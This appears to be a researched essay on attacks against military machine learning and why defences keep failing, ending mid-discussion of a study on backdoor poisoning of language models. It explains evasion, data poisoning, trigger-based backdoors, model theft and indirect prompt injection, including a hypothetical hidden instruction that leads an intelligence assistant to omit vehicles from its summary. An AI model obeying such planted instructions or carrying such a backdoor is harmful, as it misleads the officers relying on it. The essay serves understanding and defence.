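# The arms race between attackers and defenders of military machine learning

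## How military machine learning works and how it is attacked

Military machine learning is armed forces' use of software that learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. It has five main uses. Recognition software finds and labels objects in video, photographs, radar returns or sonar recordings. Guidance software steers drones when an operator cannot. Decision-support systems gather data and propose assessments, targets or actions to a commander. Network-defence software looks for signs of intrusion in computer traffic. Language-model assistants use the same technology as commercial chatbots to summarise reports and answer questions from staff.

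An opponent has good reason to interfere with all five, and adversarial machine learning is the field that studies how. Two works supply most of the vocabulary. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) is a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) contains the standard list of attacks, in a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and revises.

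### A drone, a detector and a targeting cell

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a surveillance drone films a road. Software on the ground examines each frame, draws a box round anything that looks like a vehicle, and adds a label ("lorry", "tank", "rocket launcher") and a confidence score. These detections go to a targeting cell, the group of officers who decide what to strike.

The core of the software is a model, a mathematical function that turns the pixels of a frame into boxes, labels and scores. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and Lohn says a model can have anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of them. To train the model, analysts first label thousands of old frames by hand. A training program then runs the model on those frames, uses a formula called the loss function to measure the gap between its outputs and the analysts' labels, and adjusts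 the parameters slightly to shrink the gap. After many rounds, the parameters reflect the patterns that went with the word "tank" in that archive. Nobody chose those patterns, and while some will be sensible, such as tracks and a turret, others may be accidents, such as the colour of the soil at the proving ground where photographers found most of their tanks.

In deployment, the trained model analyses footage that nobody has labelled. Some operators freeze the model at that point and others keep retraining it on new footage. Either way, the model is only one part of a larger system, so fooling it does not by itself fool the force. Lohn gives the example of a driverless car whose camera misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph sign. The car may still stop, because its radar or laser picks up the crossing traffic. The targeting cell has a similar safeguard if a second sensor covers the road or an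 officer checks the frame.

### The attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can influence it: its inputs, training data, software, suppliers, links and operators. For the drone software, that includes the road, because anyone who parks a vehicle there affects what the camera records. It also includes the radio link, the archive of labelled frames, the company that sold the starting model, and the officers who read the output. Much of this is outside any area the force could guard. Lohn points out that the two most popular ways of making a model err do not require breaking into the machine learning system.

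Security specialists sort harms by the property that an attacker breaks. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers, an attack on confidentiality extracts information that its owner wanted to keep secret, and an attack on availability slows or stops the system. Lohn applied this triad from general cybersecurity to machine learning for a policy audience. Vassilev and colleagues also use it, but they call confidentiality "privacy". For models that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker bypasses the owner's restrictions on outputs.

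### Making the model wrong

Evasion means changing a deployed model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, which was reasonable because it had no category for universities. After small changes to the pixels, the classifier labelled the picture a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence, though the two versions look identical to a human. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

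The method is training turned round. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The attacker holds the parameters *θ* fixed and adjusts the image *x*, looking for a change *δ* that makes the loss for the true label *y* as large as possible:

maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The cap *ε* keeps the change small. In the Healy Hall attack, it limited how much any pixel's value could change. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "triceratops", an attacker instead minimises the loss for that label.

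Lohn, however, was editing a file and had an exact copy of the model. An enemy crew under the drone can alter only the vehicle, and the alteration has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Vassilev and colleagues list physical attacks that worked in experiments, including printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier. The drone software is an object detector, and they note that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the attacker has to beat the model in many boxes at several scales. Whether paint, nets and decoys can do this in the field is a separate question. Real attackers do not always use optimisation. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping,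 masking and blurring.

Attackers can also target guidance software. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey attacks on models that learn by trial and error, a technique used for robots and driverless cars. They name five targets: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy, which is the learned rule for choosing the next action. A successful attack on such a model causes a wrong turn, rather than the wrong label that results from an attack on the detector.

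Data poisoning attacks the model earlier, by corrupting the data it learns from, or draws on in use, to change its behaviour. In the crudest version, someone with access to the archive relabels every frame of a certain rocket launcher as a lorry. A subtler version leaves the labels alone. Lohn describes a malware author who first releases harmless code that resembles the malware, so that an antivirus program that learns from it comes to treat such code as safe. Similarly, an attacker could drive civilian lorries under a distinctive canopy for months, so that analysts correctly label them as civilian, and then put the same canopy on rocket launchers.

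That ruse works only if the model keeps learning from new footage. The documented civilian cases likewise involved systems that updated themselves from material outsiders could submit. Vassilev and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. They judge that poisoning systems without such updates is difficult in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training.

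A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a single class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any picture with the patch. A military trigger might be a panel painted on a vehicle's roof, and the classifier would label every vehicle carrying it a "lorry". Acceptance tests would not reveal the backdoor unless a tester happened to include the panel. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without access to the force's own archive, because many developers start from a model that somebody else has trained. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors in such models can persist after further training on clean data.

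The newest of these attacks targets language models. Suppose the targeting cell has an assistant that merges the drone's detections with captured papers, intercepted messages and web posts, and writes a morning summary. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. An opponent who expects the cell to collect a certain document can hide an instruction in it to leave all vehicles near one village out of the summary. This is called indirect prompt injection. Researchers have used it on civilian systems to produce false summaries and to suppress chosen sources. The victim is usually the legitimate user, who typed nothing wrong and may notice nothing odd in the result.

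### Stealing the model, or stopping it

In model theft, or model extraction, the attacker submits inputs, records the outputs and builds a working imitation. Lohn writes that a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough to learn how a model works. Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious, citing proofs that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy generally takes too much computation to be practical. A rough imitation is still feasible, and is often enough for the next attack. But an enemy cannot just send frames to the targeting cell's software and record the answers, and watching which vehicles get hit would be slow and expensive. Capturing the hardware is more promising. Lohn compares his own position in the Healy Hall attack to that of someone who has recovered a crashed spy drone and can design camouflage against other drones of the same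 type. Other attacks on confidentiality target the training data. If that data included classified imagery, the model's answers may reveal some of it.

Attacks on availability had drawn the least research when Lohn wrote. One kind, the energy-latency attack, uses inputs that force the hardware to do far more computation than normal, which uses more time and power and heats the hardware. For the drone software, this could be a scene that takes so long to process that detections arrive after the vehicles have left. Poisoning can also make a model unavailable by lowering its accuracy on all inputs until the officers stop using it, though such a broad drop is fairly easy to notice.

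The attacks also differ in the access they demand. The table follows the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues.

| Attack | Property it breaks | What the attacker must control or reach |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | The scene or the frames that the deployed model receives |
| Data poisoning | Integrity or availability | Part of the training data |
| Backdoor | Integrity | The training data or the model, and later an input with the trigger |
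| Model theft | Confidentiality | The model's answers to chosen inputs |
| Energy-latency attack | Availability | Inputs to the running model |
| Hidden instructions | Any of the three | A document that the language model will read |

### Malfunction, jamming and hacking

Military writing tends not to separate these attacks from older threats. Shaza Arif's "Understanding Adversarial AI" (2025), an opinion article in The Forge, a site of Australia's Department of Defence, describes evasion attacks on radar and poisoning attacks on the sonar models that distinguish friendly ships from hostile ones. It also lists spoofed radars and compromised communication channels. Arif describes possible attacks but cites no recorded attack of this kind on a military system.

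Vassilev and colleagues usefully narrow the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Three boundaries follow from this definition, and each has a case that is hard to classify.

An ordinary malfunction involves no adversary. For example, a detector may miss a tank in snow because its training data included few tanks in snow. When a detector misses a tank because of mud on the vehicle, the miss is a malfunction if the mud came from the road, but evasion if the crew smeared it on to defeat the detector. The pixels are the same in both cases, so the targeting cell cannot tell from the detector's output which one occurred.

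Jamming drowns a link or a sensor in noise. It would blind a human viewer just as thoroughly, so it does not exploit the way the model learned. Weak interference is harder to classify when it leaves faint bands across the picture that make the detector miss a tank an officer can still see. An opponent who tunes the interference to do this is carrying out an evasion attack by radio.

Conventional hacking exploits flaws in computers and networks, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform a model runs on to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. An intruder who breaks into the archive server and swaps labels commits both an ordinary hack and data poisoning. The poisoning matters more for the repair, because expelling the intruder secures the server but does not fix any model already trained on the swapped labels.

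### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target model, from everything (white-box) to nothing (black-box). Most real situations lie in between. Researchers study the white-box case because it shows how a system performs against the worst opponent, including one who uses knowledge of the defence to design an attack that beats it, known as an adaptive attack. In the literature, a black-box attacker can often still query the model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

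An attacker who cannot query the target model, as the enemy crew on the road mostly could not, depends on transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses full knowledge of the substitute to craft adversarial examples against it, and then uses them on the real target. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. Researchers have used a substitute to evade Proofpoint's commercial email filter.

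Lohn expected the altered Healy Hall picture to fool other classifiers too, but thought that making them all answer "triceratops" would be much harder without access to the model. By the same logic, a crew with no access to the detector has a better chance of getting its tank misclassified than of getting it classified specifically as an ambulance.

### Three claims about the contest

People who expect attackers and defenders to drive each other into an arms race are making three separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the other two.

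1. New defences open new ways to attack. A protective measure adds components, data sources or routines of its own, and an adversary can turn these against the system.
2. Dependence on automated decisions raises the cost of a single successful attack. Dependence here means that a force can no longer do a task acceptably once the system is removed, so that a failure leaves nothing adequate to fall back on.
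3. Rivalry between the United States, China and Russia strengthens both effects. It presses each state to field systems early, and to invest in counter-AI, military action meant to deceive, degrade or destroy an opponent's AI systems.

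## Why defences against adaptive attackers keep failing

In an attack-defence arms race, each side responds to the other's last move. A force trains its detector to find targets despite a camouflage pattern, the enemy changes the pattern, and the force retrains the detector. Radar operators and jammers went through the same cycle in the Second World War. A move is useful only against what the opponent is using at the time. By contrast, when two states compete to train the most capable model, each would benefit from a better model even if the other gave up. A state can win that race and lose the attack-defence race, because a very capable model may still be easy to fool.

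*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that comes after the defender has completely specified the defence and is limited only by the threat model, the agreed list of what an attacker can do. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can respond to the new version. Giving the attacker the last move resembles deployment, where a fielded model can stay the same for months while the enemy keeps trying attacks against it.

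### Robust training as a two-move game

Robust training, also called adversarial training, puts the attacker's search for a harmful change inside the training program. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

minimise over *θ*: E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*

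Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its true label, and *D* is the distribution of these pairs. For a drone detector, *D* represents the kind of footage the force expects. *E* is the average over *D*. As before, *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L* for the loss and *δ* for the attacker's change. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make.

The defender first chooses the model's parameters, *θ*. The attacker sees *θ* and, for each picture, picks the change from the allowed set *S* that raises the model's loss the most. The defender anticipates this and looks for the parameters that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, the training program alternates between two steps. It alters each picture in many small steps that raise the loss, correcting the total change whenever it falls outside *S*, and then adjusts the parameters to make the model label the altered pictures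 correctly.

If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no change in *S* can fool the model, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside *S*. In most experiments, *S* contains the changes that move no colour value by more than a fixed amount, often 8 steps on a scale of 255. A camouflage net changes thousands of pixels by far more than that, so a detector could resist every change in *S* and still miss a tank under a net. Enlarging *S* helps only up to a point. If *S* includes changes that hide the tank completely, no label is right any more. Nobody knows how to define "everything a crew could do to a vehicle" as a set that a program can search.

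Even within *S*, the training program finds a bad change but cannot prove that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test pictures, and the searches for a given picture ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other attackers who follow the slope of the loss would do no better, but accepted that isolated worse points might exist.

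### Why retraining is not a patch

When engineers patch ordinary software, they find the faulty lines, rewrite them, and can usually work out which inputs the change affects, though some patches fail. A trained model has no faulty lines to rewrite. The parameters that produce a wrong answer on one picture also shape the answers on every other picture, so developers can only add examples of the attack and train the model again. They then know that it handles those examples, but they still have to test whether it handles variations on them.

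The clearest test of defences against adaptive attackers comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers nevertheless trained an adversary that beat it in 97 percent of games by leading it to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs could beat the adversary, and human players easily learn to spot its trick. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether KataGo could learn to spot it too.

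KataGo's developer had already trained the program on positions that showed the trick, and the repaired program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the repaired program, using 8 percent of the computing that had gone into the defence. It won 92 percent of games with a slight variation on the same trick. Next they ran nine rounds of attack and retraining. The final program beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program, won 81 percent of games against it. They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it lost 78 percent of its games to an adapted version of the old adversary.

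The defences did help. The adversary that won 81 percent of games won only 4 percent when the program searched eight times as much before each move. Stopping any fixed attack also took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. But few settings favour a defender as much as Go, which has exact rules and few legal moves. An enemy crew with paint and netting has far more options, though it lacks the unlimited access to the program's network that these adversaries had.

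### The record of broken defences

Image classifiers have the longest history of broken defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers broke ten detection methods in 2017, seven of nine defences from a leading conference in 2018, and thirteen more defences in 2020.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) is the most informative study, because by then the field knew about the problem. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. Nearly all the original papers had included tests against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen, and most of the defended models were no more accurate under attack than an ordinary one. One defence, for example, replaced a component of the network so that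 tiny changes in the input made the output jump abruptly. Attack programs that relied on following a smooth slope failed, which made the model look robust, but an attacker could still find adversarial examples by searching in another way.

Tramèr and colleagues fixed their list of defences before they knew the results and reported every case on it, which partly answers the objection that researchers who set out to break defences will pick weak ones. They found that the original tests had been too weak to support the numbers in the papers, but did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless. Defences are still being tested too weakly. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines a newer kind of defence, which gives the model extra, meaningless labels to assign to altered pictures. Standard attack software stops once the model assigns such a label, even though this does the defender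 no harm, and so it overestimates the defence. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same weak testing in defences meant to stop attackers from recovering private training data.

Language models went through a faster version of this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including protective instructions, extra training, separate filters and hidden checks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers, who collectively succeeded in every scenario the study examined, including ones where an automated search had failed.

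The strongest counterevidence comes from newer models. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that hand-made adaptive attacks on three commercial models succeeded only 2.1 to 5.6 percent of the time, and concludes that attack development now lags behind defence. In a later Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues agree that fixed attacks stopped working on leading models by mid-2025 and that human attackers have nearly run out of successes against some of them. But when they set a team of cooperating AI agents to search for attacks in 100 artificial scenarios, the agents still found ones that worked. Resistance fell markedly in every target model as the attacking model became more capable. Several open-weight models resisted poorly despite high scores on general tests.

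Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's task easier in two ways. The hidden instruction was to perform an irrelevant and usually harmless action, so a model's knowledge of security was unlikely to make it refuse. They also switched off the protections that normally surround Google's Gemini models. Their study therefore shows that the underlying weakness remains, but it doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed against a complete system in use.

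Armies can also keep their models secret, whereas the attackers in all these experiments could inspect the target or at least query it many times. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, think that secrecy stops most attacks that need the model's parameters, and that limits on queries stop most of the rest. An attacker can still develop an attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the target. Across nine such attacks and 181 models, attackers did better when the substitute matched the target, meaning that both had robust training or neither did. So an enemy can gain just by learning whether a detector had robust training. This evidence suggests that secrecy is valuable, but an army can lose it if the enemy captures a single drone that carries the model.

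### What a certificate guarantees, and what it costs

An empirical defence is one that has survived the attacks tried against it. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given picture, no change within a stated distance alters the model's answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test pictures for which a verification program proves this. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under a tested attack of the same size, because a picture may survive the test only because the attack was weak. No adaptive attacker can beat the proof with changes within the stated distance, so the defender doesn't need to respond to new attacks that stay within it.

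Randomised smoothing, a widely used method, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large margin, a small change to the original picture cannot overturn it, and a proof gives the size of change within which this holds. The proof usually carries a small, stated chance of error because it relies on a sample of noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but loses some accuracy on clean pictures.

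The certified distances remain short. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 12.5 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and 24.8 percent on the larger ImageNet collection, for changes with a total length of 2.0. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that length moves each colour value by little more than one step in 255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* states that certified distances are usually smaller than changes a person cannot see, and that certification takes a lot of computing. The proof does not cover changes outside the certified distance. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the "Shadow Attack", which makes changes that exceed the certified limit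 but still look natural, and so obtains a certificate for a wrong answer.

Robust training without certificates also lowers accuracy, and the loss is easier to measure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ordinary pictures, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the test. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6 percent of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28 percent under attack, up from the 46 percent under attack that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. But the best ordinary model scored 99.5 percent on ordinary pictures, so the robust one makes nearly thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking.

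Part of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a theorem about cases in which a classifier becomes accurate by combining many weak clues. An attacker can reverse such clues with small changes, so a robust classifier has to ignore them, which makes it less accurate. For a drone detector, the weak clues might be faint textures or shadows that usually help it find tanks. A detector that ignores them will miss more vehicles, even when the enemy isn't trying to fool it.

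### Five hundred tries

Suppose that a detector catches 99 percent of hostile inputs and that an attacker makes 500 independent tries. The chance that the detector catches all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. The attacker therefore gets through at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3 percent

If a detector catches 99 percent of attacks, an attacker who makes 69 independent tries has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. A detector that catches 99.9 percent misses a tenth as many attacks, but an attacker who makes 500 tries still has about a 39 percent chance of getting through.

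Repeated attempts help an attacker who can send thousands of documents at no cost much more than one who must drive a real vehicle under a drone each time. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker limited to 20 attempts has only about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Each detected attempt also gives the defender a chance to find the attacker. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of attempts, and each time it catches one, the defender has a one in ten chance of tracing the source and shutting it down permanently. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever getting through is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9 percent. This assumes that somebody investigates the alarms, which is harder when most of them are false.

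The weakest assumption is that the tries are independent. If all 500 are copies of one trick, the detector will probably treat them all alike, and the chance of success stays near 1 percent. In a milder case, *AttriGuard* (2026) gave an adaptive attacker 500 queries per task instead of 200 against its own defence for language models, and the success rate did not rise. It also tested an older detector, PIGuard. Fixed attacks got past PIGuard 4.92 percent of the time, while attacks that the attacker could revise after each failure got past it 52.46 percent of the time. The successful adaptive attacks took a median of 4.5 queries. An attacker who learns from each try can therefore do much better than the formula predicts. But learning requires feedback, and an enemy who plants a document for an intelligence cell to collect may never find out how the cell's software handled it.

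Correlation also matters for layered defences. If two detectors each miss 1 percent of attacks independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both, and the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries falls to about 5 percent. If both miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats the benefit of stacking safeguards as dependent on what they have in common. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters in tests, but they still recommend filters as a way to stop unskilled attackers using few resources.

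### Does automation speed up attack or defence?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks could not be automated because each defence needed an expert to study it. If that still held, the supply of experts would limit the pace of the arms race. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim by giving AI agents the papers and code behind 51 real implementations of image defences. The best agent succeeded 21 percent of the time. Another succeeded on 75 percent of simplified teaching versions but only 13 percent of the real ones, mostly because research code is messy. These figures come from much weaker models than those now available, and the later success of Kurakin and colleagues' agents suggests that the supply of experts is becoming less of a limit.

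Conventional hacking shows a similar trend. *ExploitGym* (2026) measures whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With a two-hour limit and standard defences disabled, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Turning the defences on substantially reduced these successes but did not eliminate them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that current safeguards rely on assumptions about attackers' skills and resources that become less reliable as agents improve.

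Defenders can use the same skills, however, and that paper proposes that they build offensive agents and use them first. A defender can test its own model with full access and no fear of detection, which few enemies can do. The Go experiments strengthen this case, because the hardest step there was finding new attacks, and making that step easier would remove the main obstacle to training against more of them. Kurakin and colleagues mention GPT-Red, a system that already uses an attacking model to make the defending model more robust.

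*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. The arguments for attackers include that they need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems running. The arguments for defenders include that they design the networks, can watch what happens in them, and can build them to recover. Lohn considers how AI might change each argument, calls these assessments preliminary, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

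In ordinary software, automation helps both sides find flaws, and the defender can usually close any flaw it finds first. But a defender who is first to find an attack on a trained model still has to retrain the model, check that accuracy has not dropped, and hope that the repair covers variations of the attack. Automation has so far helped more with finding attacks than with repairing models. Unless that changes, faster tools probably favour the attacker when the target is a model, especially where a force takes months to approve and field a new version.

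## How a new defence creates a new way to attack

An attacker who cannot get round a defence may be able to use it instead. The argument that defences enlarge the attack surface runs as follows:

1. A defence adds something to a system: a component, a flow of data, or an assumption that a model has learned.
2. An adversary can influence that addition.
3. The system therefore has more points at which an adversary can influence it.

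A defence can create a new way to attack if it adds something to the system and the enemy can reach what was added. Some defences add nothing. A force that cuts an unneeded network link, or freezes a model that used to retrain itself, removes an entry point. Other defences add something the enemy may be unable to reach, such as a set of test footage kept in a locked room. But many of the defences that armed forces are likely to want meet both conditions.

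Even then, the conclusion is only about the number of entry points. Total risk also depends on how often attacks through each one succeed and how much damage they do. A defence that nearly closes a dangerous entry point and opens a much less dangerous one has lowered the total risk. Writers on the subject tend to assert that entry points multiply without measuring total risk. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, argues that network defences that keep learning will inevitably create new ways to attack them, but presents this as part of a deliberate worst case. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, warns that fixing one weakness in a military model "may inadvertently amplify others", but gives no figures.

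### Resistance to one change, weakness to another

Robust training protects a model against a chosen set of changes. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, two specialists whom Hoffman quotes, compare such defences to a game of whack-a-mole because they close some vulnerabilities and leave others open. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved a stronger claim for a simple case, that hardening a model against one kind of change can make it weaker against another.

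In this setting, a classifier has to predict a label *y*, either +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, which equals *y* most of the time, and *d* weak clues. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of *yα*/√*d*, where *α* is a constant. If *d* is 10,000 and *α* is 2, each weak clue averages only 0.02 in the right direction, but a classifier that adds up all 10,000 is right about 97.7 percent of the time.

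One attacker may change every clue by up to 0.04. This hardly moves the strong clue, but it reverses the average of every weak one, so the classifier that adds up the weak clues is wrong about 97.7 percent of the time. Another attacker may make changes that total no more than 2. By using it all on the strong clue, he flips that clue from +1 to −1, which defeats any classifier that relies on it but barely affects the sum of the weak clues. Each classifier therefore resists only one of the attackers. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

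A detector on a drone might recognise a vehicle by one strong clue, such as the outline of its turret, or by thousands of faint textures, each a weak clue. A sheet over the turret would defeat a detector that relied on the outline, and a thin coat of dull paint over the whole vehicle would defeat one that relied on the textures.

Results on real images are less bleak, and Tramèr and Boneh stress that their setting is much simpler than real data. When they trained image models against several kinds of change at once, the models usually made 5 to 10 percent more errors than models trained against each kind alone. Later results are mixed. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how a short course of extra training against each of 21 attacks changed a model's resistance to the others. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. But training against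 small pixel changes improved resistance to most natural-looking changes, while training against most natural-looking changes reduced resistance to pixel changes. *S2O* (2026) reports a training method that set a new best result on CIFAR-10 for resisting three kinds of change at once. The trade-off therefore looks like a strong tendency that better training can reduce.

Hardening one model can also put others at risk. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarial examples made on a robustly trained model fool other models more often than those made on an ordinary one, and they transfer best to other robust models. This is probably because robust training leads different models to rely more on the same meaningful features. So if an army publishes a hardened detector or loses one to the enemy, it gives the enemy a better tool for attacking its allies' detectors than an ordinary detector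 would.

A related defence weakens the model even when nobody attacks it. In the RAND Corporation report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested what they call shelved models. The defender splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and fields one of them. If the enemy steals that model, the defender replaces it with another from the shelf. An attack designed for the stolen model is then less effective against the unfamiliar replacement.

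The drawback of shelving is that each model learns from less data. In RAND's test on CIFAR-10, a single model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy under a black-box attack, while three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10 to 12 percent. The single model's accuracy fell to 8 percent against an attacker who had stolen its parameters. Shelving therefore raises accuracy by 2 to 4 points if a theft has occurred and lowers it by 6 to 8 if not. On these figures, it is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above roughly 60 to 80 percent and the force notices the theft and swaps the model in time. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise it only where such an attack is very likely. Their model was small and classified only 73 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, so the threshold for a military detector could be quite different.

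### When the guard is a model: Cylance in 2019

Many defences are themselves trained models and share the weaknesses of other models. Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. Such a network can catch malware that nobody has catalogued yet, unlike older products that look for known signatures.

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that they had worked out how the network reached its scores. They had noticed that it was strongly biased in favour of one computer game. If a malicious file also contained certain strings of characters, its score moved towards "harmless". An attacker only had to append these strings to the malware, not rewrite it. Hoffman reports that this got 84 percent of a sample of 384 malicious files past the product. Skylight's summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database,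 gives "close to 90%" for the same sample.

Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the trick as a "universal bypass". *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an independent advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that the company's internal tests found a lower success rate of 50 percent, and adds that an attacker would need little effort either way. Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July, released a patch on 21 July and declared the problem fully fixed. The patch added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

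The CERT Coordination Center accepted that the patch should stop those particular strings and make similar tricks harder to find. It still expected the remaining features to leave an attacker enough room to evade detection. It inferred this from models in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged in its advisory that public evidence about computer files was lacking.

This case fits the premises well because Cylance had added a component that learned an assumption about what harmless files look like, and outsiders could supply files that met it. The advisory links the flaw to unusual design choices that Cylance had made so that the product could whitelist files, or mark them as safe. Whitelists are meant to reduce false alarms, so a feature that made the defence more usable seems to have given attackers a way past it.

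Installing the product would have left customers worse off only if they had removed some other protection to make way for it. Malware that slips past an antivirus program can do what it would have done on an unprotected computer, and even in Skylight's test the product stopped about one file in six. The CERT Coordination Center therefore advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and customers to add a separate check on their network or email server.

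A defence that acts on its own can do harm that would not have occurred without it. Hoffman imagines a system that rearranges a network to contain intruders. If an attacker has poisoned its training, the system might connect an infected machine to healthy ones instead of isolating it. An attacker could also make a detector flag legitimate files as malware until the staff stop trusting it.

### Poisoning the supply of updates

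Hoffman notes that a model of normal network traffic needs constant revision as legitimate and malicious activity changes. Some of the data for these revisions comes from the network that the intruder is in, so a patient intruder may be able to train the detector to accept the intrusion as normal. In one demonstration that Hoffman cites, researchers altered only 1 percent of a malware detector's training data, and the detector then passed 97 percent of malicious files that carried a chosen mark.

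One percent of a very large dataset is still a lot of data, so the largest models used to seem the safest from poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each of these began as normal text and continued with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

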